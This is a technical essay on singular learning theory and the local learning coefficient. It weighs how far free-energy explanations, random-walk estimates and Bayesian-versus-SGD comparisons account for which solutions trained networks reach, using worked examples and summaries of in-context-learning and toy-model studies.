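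It has content, because the model predicts conditions that played no part in the fit. But the fitted numbers partly describe the optimizer. They reflect how fast a particular network learns a particular task, and another optimizer might need new ones. The analysis also takes the two candidates as given. And it gives a single answer for each N and D, whereas seeds near Gibson and colleagues' lower threshold split into two groups. Their task involves four strategies, so it isn't a direct test, but a smooth average of two predictors couldn't produce such a split. (Liam Carroll and colleagues offer a related trade-off for linear regression, with the local learning coefficient as the measure of complexity.)

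### What the minimum predicts

At the height of its in-context learning, the 2023 network gets every training prompt right and its loss is low. The loss can still fall, though, and the ability fades as it does. A theorist who examined the network at its height might naturally explain that it uses the examples in the prompt because training minimizes the loss and using the examples does too. But using the examples doesn't minimize the loss in this setup, and the network has the ability because training hasn't gone on for longer.

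A network stopped early has not reached the optimum, and being near it does not save the explanation if the mechanism is one that more training would remove. An explanation by optimum predicts that the mechanism is absent, so the closer the network comes to the optimum, the worse the prediction fits the network as it was when training stopped. Similarly, the few steps that turn a well-calibrated model into an overconfident one lower the training loss.

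The theorist can add an L2 penalty to the objective. With a suitable penalty, in-context learning lasted as long as the runs did, so the optimum of the penalized loss may well include it. If so, that optimum would explain the ability in a network trained with the penalty, but not in a network trained without it that has the same ability at step 500,000. The two networks could behave alike on every test of in-context learning, so finding out which explanation applies would require training them further or knowing how each was trained.

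For large language models, the theorist has a stronger reply. Text may contain more tasks than any model can memorize. If so, language models are like Gibson and colleagues' transformer above 7,000 chains, where the network must generalize to reach its lowest possible loss, and an explanation by optimum is correct. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the variety and skew of natural language might be why nobody had documented the fading in large models. But in their own experiments, these features only delayed the fading.

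In any run of practical length, a model below the threshold with a very long delay would look the same as one above it. Gibson and colleagues used a more promising method than training for longer. They measured how the delay grows with the variety of the data in runs short enough to finish, and estimated the level of variety at which it becomes infinite. Without such an estimate, if in-context learning lasts until the end of pretraining, the model could be above the threshold or could just have a very long delay.

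## Explanations from degenerate minima when the network is not at one

Wurgaft and colleagues measured the complexity of a solution by compressing computer code. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, measures it by the geometry of the loss around a minimum. Researchers use the theory to explain why a network ends up with one solution rather than another. But its central quantity is defined only at a minimum, and many of the networks they apply it to are probably not at one.

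### Counting the weights near a minimum

Take a minimum w* of the expected loss, and a small ball around it in which no weights have a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Watanabe's original coefficient describes the whole set of global minima. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined the version for a single local minimum. It is the more practical one because, as Cullen and colleagues note, researchers can rarely get to a global minimum.

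For the loss ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of area 2πε, so λ is 1. For the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², they form a strip along the curve ab = 1 whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Halving ε halves the disc but leaves 71% of the strip. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, a flat direction adds nothing, and a direction in which the loss rises like w⁴ adds ¼. (Where valleys cross, a power of log(1/ε) can also multiply the volume. This happens at the origin if the target of the two-weight network is 0 instead of 1.)

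Unlike sharpness, the coefficient λ is the same at every point of the curve, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss leaves λ unchanged. This invariance holds only in the limit of small ε. At any fixed ε, the strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1), which changes c.

A low coefficient means that a solution is simple for a particular network to represent, and the solution may not be simple in any other sense. Lau and colleagues give the example of a network with one weight w and the output

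w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is ½ at w = 1, where the network computes f₁, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes the lookup table. By this measure the lookup table is much the simpler of the two. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that in real networks the two senses of simplicity are closer, but they leave this as a question for later work.

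### How the balance shifts with more data

The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior distribution φ over the weights. After n examples its posterior distribution is proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w))φ(w), where Lₙ is the training loss. Consider the region around one minimum. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n add almost nothing to the region's total probability, so the total is roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this total is the free energy:

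F = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n + smaller terms

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.001 higher than solution B's, but its coefficient is 10 lower.

| Examples n | Penalty on A for its higher loss, 0.001n | Penalty on B for its higher coefficient, 10 log n | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69 | A |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | A |
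| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | B |

The odds switch abruptly, from about 400 to 1 for A at 110,000 examples to about 2,000 to 1 for B at 125,000. If two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favors the one with the lower coefficient once n is large. *Patterning: The Dual of Interpretability* (2026) likewise describes the coefficient as determining which of several equally good solutions the posterior favors.

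The smaller terms can matter a lot in a large network. If A's region is also twice as wide as B's in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is larger by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This adds 693 to B's penalty at every n and moves the switch from 117,000 examples to about 829,000.

The optimum of the free energy changes with n, as the favored predictor did in the model of Wurgaft and colleagues.

### What has to hold for a real network

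The formula applies to a local minimum of the expected loss that has no equally good but more degenerate weights nearby. It holds for large n, and no general rule gives how large n must be before the first two terms dominate. Its proof also requires the loss to be smoother than it sometimes is in networks with ReLU neurons, and it requires a condition on how the loss varies between examples. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data satisfy that condition.

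The formula also describes a learner that samples from the posterior, while engineers train networks with SGD or Adam. In the two-weight loss, if the prior treats both signs alike, the posterior gives equal probability to the two branches of the curve ab = 1, wherever the learner starts. Gradient descent with small steps stays on the branch that it reaches first. The posterior therefore does not depend on the route taken in training, but for SGD this independence has to be shown. A language model trained on each text once also has no fixed dataset of n examples for the formula to describe, so researchers treat training time as a stand-in for n. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists it as a central open question whether this geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

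### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a large network, but Lau and colleagues found a way to estimate λ by a random walk. The walk starts at the trained weights w* and takes small gradient steps with added noise, while a weak pull keeps it near its starting point. In the long run it visits weights with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

where γ is the strength of the pull and β is 1/log n. The estimate is

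λ̂ = nβ × (average loss on the walk − loss at w*)

This works because, if V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss on the walk is λ/(nβ). In a direction with quadratic curvature, the average excess is ½/(nβ) regardless of how high the curvature is, because the walk spreads less when the curvature is higher.

Estimates of the learning coefficient can be checked in deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices, because mathematicians have worked out the exact values. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates matched these values in networks with up to 100 million weights, including when they started the walk from weights found by SGD. No exact values are known for ordinary networks, so they compared networks with one another. In ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates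 and higher test accuracy, although the training loss was close to zero in most runs. They changed one setting at a time, and the ranking held across five seeds per setting.

The estimate also depends on how long the walk lasts. A walk spreads slowly along directions of low curvature and undercounts them if it stops early. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slight upward trend in the loss along the walk can mean the estimate is much too low.

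### What the estimate means away from a minimum

If w* is not a minimum, some of the weights around it have a lower loss. The volume V(ε) then doesn't shrink to zero with ε, and the coefficient is undefined. The walk still produces a number, and for a simple loss we can work out what it measures. A direction with curvature S contributes

½ × nβS/(nβS + γ)

This is ½ for a steep direction and almost nothing for a flat one. For a negative S the contribution is negative, and once nβ|S| exceeds γ the walk runs away. A slope g along an otherwise flat direction contributes

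−(nβg)²/γ

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a slope of 0.001 contributes −1, enough to cancel the contributions of two steep directions. A positive estimate is no evidence that the weights are at a minimum, because positive and negative contributions can add up to a plausible total.

Oscillation has a similar effect. In the two-weight cycle at step size 1.1, the walk with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1 moves from either point of the cycle into the valley, where the loss is close to zero. The estimated coefficients are about −56 and −30, while the coefficient of every minimum in the valley is ½.

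Lau and colleagues say that estimates can be negative because the walk starts away from a minimum or wanders into a region of lower loss. They suggest smaller steps, a shorter walk or a stronger pull toward the starting point. But smaller steps or a shorter walk may leave the region underexplored, and a strong pull can outweigh the loss. In their ResNet experiments, they removed the few runs with negative or diverging estimates by hand.

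### The height at which a network sits

Even at a true minimum, the exponent can look different from different heights above it. Take the loss

L(w) = 0.01w² + w⁴

Close to zero the first term dominates and λ is ½. Farther out the second term dominates, and the volume grows as if λ were ¼. The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. The exponent at a given height is the percentage by which the volume grows when the height rises by 1%.

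| Height ε above the minimum | Width of the region below that height | Exponent at that height |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.00001 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

If the pull is negligible, the random walk gives 0.26 with nβ = 30 and 0.49 with nβ = 1,000,000. Both values correctly describe the loss at the heights the walk explores.

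Which exponent matters depends on how far training gets. With very small steps from w = 1, gradient descent reaches w = 0.1 at time 10 but does not reach a loss of 0.000001 until about time 98. A run that stops at time 5 never reaches the region that the coefficient describes. The problem gets worse as the quadratic term shrinks. With 0.000001w² in place of 0.01w², λ is still ½, but the exponent looks like ¼ at every loss well above 10⁻¹².

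### A transformer that passes through a simpler solution

The best evidence that the free-energy formula is informative about ordinary training comes from Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They studied a form of in-context learning that fades with more training, on the kind of regression problem that Turnbull and Simon used. Each prompt contained 16 noisy input-output pairs. The vector of eight coefficients relating outputs to inputs, which they call the task, came from a fixed pool.

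Here too, a network can either memorize the pool or fit a regression to the prompt, in this case a ridge regression. Memorizing gives the lowest expected loss for any finite pool, but its advantage shrinks as the pool grows.

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers, each with two layers and 2.65 million weights, on pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks or on an unlimited supply. All the networks started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps with Adam. With up to 128 tasks, the final networks behaved like the memorizing predictor. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they were somewhere in between.

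Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. With 16 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 and rose afterwards. With 128 tasks, it was lowest at step 14,700.

To follow this without deciding in advance what to look for, Carroll and colleagues gave the same 512 prompts to every checkpoint of every network and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the outputs vary most. The second component tracked the difference between memorizing and ridge regression. The first two components together accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce curves with turning points even from random motion. They trust the pattern because the loss on new tasks had turning points at the same times.

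They explain the pattern by the free-energy formula:

- With a small pool, memorizing has both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, so the network goes straight to it.
- With a medium pool, memorizing has the lower loss but the higher coefficient, so ridge regression comes first and later gives way.
- With a large pool, memorizing has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher coefficient, so the network stays with ridge regression.

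This requires the loss advantage of memorizing to shrink and its coefficient to rise as the pool grows, and both happened. The estimated coefficients of the final networks rose with pool size, passing the value for ridge regression at about the size where networks began to approach ridge regression temporarily during training. But above 32 tasks, the estimates for the memorizing networks leveled off, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that those networks had memorized their pools incompletely.

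The formula implies that networks trained on any finite pool of tasks must eventually stop using ridge regression, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons without reaching a firm conclusion: the networks may have been too small to memorize that many tasks, the runs may have been too short, the networks may have lost some of their ability to change, or training may differ from Bayesian learning in this respect. They also acknowledge assuming that the smaller terms in the free energy cancel, and they point out that the formula in this form doesn't cover grokking, in which complexity falls.

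Carroll and colleagues measured coefficients mainly at the end of training, although the explanation concerns a solution that the medium-pool networks only pass through. When they applied the estimator throughout training, the estimate for some of the smaller pools rose sharply around when the networks turned away from ridge regression, as the explanation predicts. For the larger pools in the range, it rose less or not at all, and late in training it fell in all of the networks. They acknowledge that such checkpoints may not be at minima.

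The medium pools raise a harder problem for the theory. If a network leaves ridge regression by following the gradient downhill, ridge regression was not a local minimum of its loss, so the coefficient is undefined there. Carroll and colleagues instead use the coefficient of networks trained on large pools. But the coefficient depends on the data as well as the weights, so it might be different for a pool of 64 tasks.

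The estimates also come from points where the loss is well above its minimum. The walks used nβ = 30, so one unit of λ̂ corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.033. An estimate of 30 would mean an average rise of 1, eight times the floor of 0.125 that noise in the outputs sets for the loss. The step size stayed at its maximum until the end of training, so Adam was probably still moving the weights around. The walks were also short, so at the published settings a direction with curvature 0.1 adds about 0.19 to the estimate instead of the full ½.

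The result supports an ordering across pool sizes. With larger pools, memorizing brings a smaller gain and the memorizing solution is more complex, and the networks behave accordingly. The result doesn't test the formula quantitatively, since Carroll and colleagues did not use the formula to predict the step at which any network would switch.

### SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

A direct comparison is possible in the smaller network studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Twelve of its 18 parameters form six vectors in a plane, one for each input, and the other six are biases. At the stationary points that matter, the vectors form a regular polygon. The losses and coefficients are known exactly for three of these points.

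| Arrangement | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with one arrow of length zero | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the unused arrow | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and saw the change between 600 and 700 examples. So for a small network at a true minimum, the formula gives the right answer at realistic amounts of data.

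They also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the losses of the known stationary points, and the estimated coefficient rose at each drop, as one would expect from the Bayesian account. But SGD moved from the pentagon to the variant with a positive bias and never to the hexagon, although the posterior strongly favors the hexagon by 1,000 examples. That variant has the same coefficient as the hexagon and a higher loss, so the two main terms of the formula rank it below the hexagon at every n.

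Chen and colleagues note that a long distance or a high barrier between two regions affects SGD but not the posterior. They therefore propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which states that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some n, but SGD need not make every move that the posterior makes. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the moves they saw and is inconclusive for two. Some of their estimates were negative at highly degenerate points, though they report that the estimates were still in the right order.

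If the hypothesis holds generally, the free energy narrows down the possible changes during training but doesn't determine which of them will occur. An explanation of why this network ends at a pentagon has to include the fact that it started near a square.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to build the missing link for the late stage of training. They treat the weights as particles diffusing through a porous material whose pores are the low-loss regions. Their theory predicts that SGD's long-run distribution in a region is a tempered version of the posterior, with the same shape but more or less concentrated depending on how easily SGD can move there.

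Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this by training many small networks on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, sorting the solutions into clusters and comparing how often SGD and a Bayesian sampler landed in each. SGD's solutions were much more concentrated in one cluster than the sampler's. After the correction for accessibility, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, they chose the length scale in the correction by checking which values gave a good match. The agreement therefore shows that some degree of tempering reconciles the two distributions, which is a weaker result than a successful prediction.

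In their second test, they fit the distance the weights travel in time t with a power of t, writing the exponent as dₛ/(2λ). The fit describes several language and vision models well, but they calculate dₛ from the fit itself, so its quality is not evidence about λ. Their theory also predicts that dₛ is at most λ, meaning that the exponent is at most ½ and the weights move no faster than in a random walk. In the vision models the exponent was 0.004 or less, so training ten times as long would move the weights only about 1% farther. A more informative result is that, in many small networks trained on handwritten digits, the average estimated coefficient correlated strongly with the total distance traveled.

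Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that SGD approaches a steady state, but they say that label noise may prevent this by maintaining a constant flow through the weights. Their theory also doesn't cover Adam. The coefficient doesn't explain every slow movement along a valley. For example, it is ½ at every point of the curve ab = 1, so it can't account for the noise-driven drift towards equal weights.

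### How much data the limit requires

A different criticism accepts that the learner is Bayesian but questions the theory's reliance on the limit of large n. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* examines a case that should suit the theory. A network with one input, 128 neurons and 256 weights must learn to output zero. If all 128 outgoing weights are zero, the fit is perfect whatever the values of the other 128 weights, so at most 128 directions affect the fit, and the theory gives a learning coefficient of 64.

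Any function this network computes can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, in which the higher terms are extremely small. With n examples, a learner can detect only the terms whose effect on the loss is larger than about 1/n. The number of such terms grows only as the square of log n, and the measured coefficient can't exceed about half that number. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles log n, so the estimate roughly quadruples. Reaching 64 would take an astronomical number of examples. A sampling experiment in the essay agrees with this growth rate, although such measurements are delicate, according to the essay.

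The essay adds that a perfectly degenerate minimum is fragile. For example, w⁴ is no longer the leading term once any quadratic term is added. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives an example closer to practice, in which the product of two smaller matrices has to reproduce a large weight matrix. The theory makes a useful prediction if some of the large matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks the singular values fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the hundredth singular value is 0.16 times the first and the thousandth is 0.06 times the first. Because there is no clear gap between large and negligible singular values, the theory's prediction for the free energy is not even roughly correct.

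These are strong arguments against the claim that the exact geometry of a minimum controls what a large network learns. They rest on small or simplified models, but larger networks and messier data would make an exactly degenerate minimum less likely. The essays don't argue that degeneracy is unimportant. In the example with 256 weights, the measured coefficient is far below 64 at any realistic n, so the network behaves as if it were more degenerate than the theory's limit implies.

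### Valleys that slope

The theory's standard picture of degeneracy is a flat valley in which every point is a minimum. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* reports a different shape in a network trained on images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which was enough to identify the class. The network learned to use both. The expected result was a direction in which one of the two skills disappeared while the loss stayed the same, since the other skill would be enough.

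No such direction appeared. If each skill determines the class of 90% of the images and leaves a guess among ten classes for the rest, either skill alone gives a loss of 0.23. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 1% of images, and the loss with both skills is 0.023. Removing one skill therefore raises the loss even though the other still works. Close to the trained weights, the loss looked like an ordinary bowl. Farther out, it had two canyons, one for each skill, and both sloped down towards the bowl.

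A loss with this shape is

L(x,y) = x²y² + 0.01(x² + y²)

Without the second term, every point on both axes would be a minimum. With it, the only minimum is the origin. A network at (1, 0) is in a canyon with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently down towards the origin. If training takes small steps, the network can stay near (1, 0) for a long time, so a theorist might mistake that point for a degenerate minimum. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a long random walk from there drifts down to the origin and gives an estimate of about −9. A short walk doesn't have time to drift that far and gives about ½, which comes from the steep walls alone.

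The slope of canyons matters for explanations of skills that a network learns one after another. If canyons were flat, a network that had learned one skill would have no gradient to lead it to the next. The slope keeps the network learning, so a network in a canyon has its skill because training hasn't yet reached the minimum. The observations come from one image task and from a network that learned modular addition, where the pattern was less tidy and skills often formed in pairs.

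### Volume around any trained network

Defenders of the theory can still use measurements of λ without relying on the limit. *Learning zero* itself accepts that estimates of λ at a finite scale are well grounded, that the size of a low-loss region controls how a Bayesian learner generalizes, and that much of this carries over to SGD in practice. On this view, the ResNet results are evidence about the size of the low-loss region around a network, whether or not there is a degenerate minimum beneath it.

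The volume around a network doesn't require a minimum either. For any weights w*, one can define a free energy as minus the logarithm of

∫ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²) dw

and compare it between networks at the same nβ and γ. This treats the two-weight cycle better than the coefficient does. The walks from its two points explore almost the same stretch of valley, so their average losses nearly agree, and the estimates of −56 and −30 differ only because the estimator subtracts the loss at each starting point. Subtracting the loss at the bottom of the valley gives ½ for both. In a large network the lowest nearby loss is unknown, but a researcher can report the average loss on the walk for several values of nβ and see how it changes with height.

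With this change, explanations of some properties no longer have to assume that the network has reached a minimum. To explain why a network still works after its weights are rounded to fewer digits, the relevant fact is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is no higher than the level that rounding reaches. The explanation holds even if the network is oscillating, drifting or not fully trained.

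This argument doesn't carry over to the question of why training produced this network. That explanation requires large regions to attract SGD, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the half-moon networks, SGD and the sampler agreed only after a fitted correction, and the six-input network went to a pentagon when the hexagon had the higher posterior probability. Researchers can test the claim in small networks by training thousands of copies from different seeds and comparing how often each solution appears with the volume around it. If the starting weights predict the frequencies better than the volumes do, the explanation has to include the starting weights.
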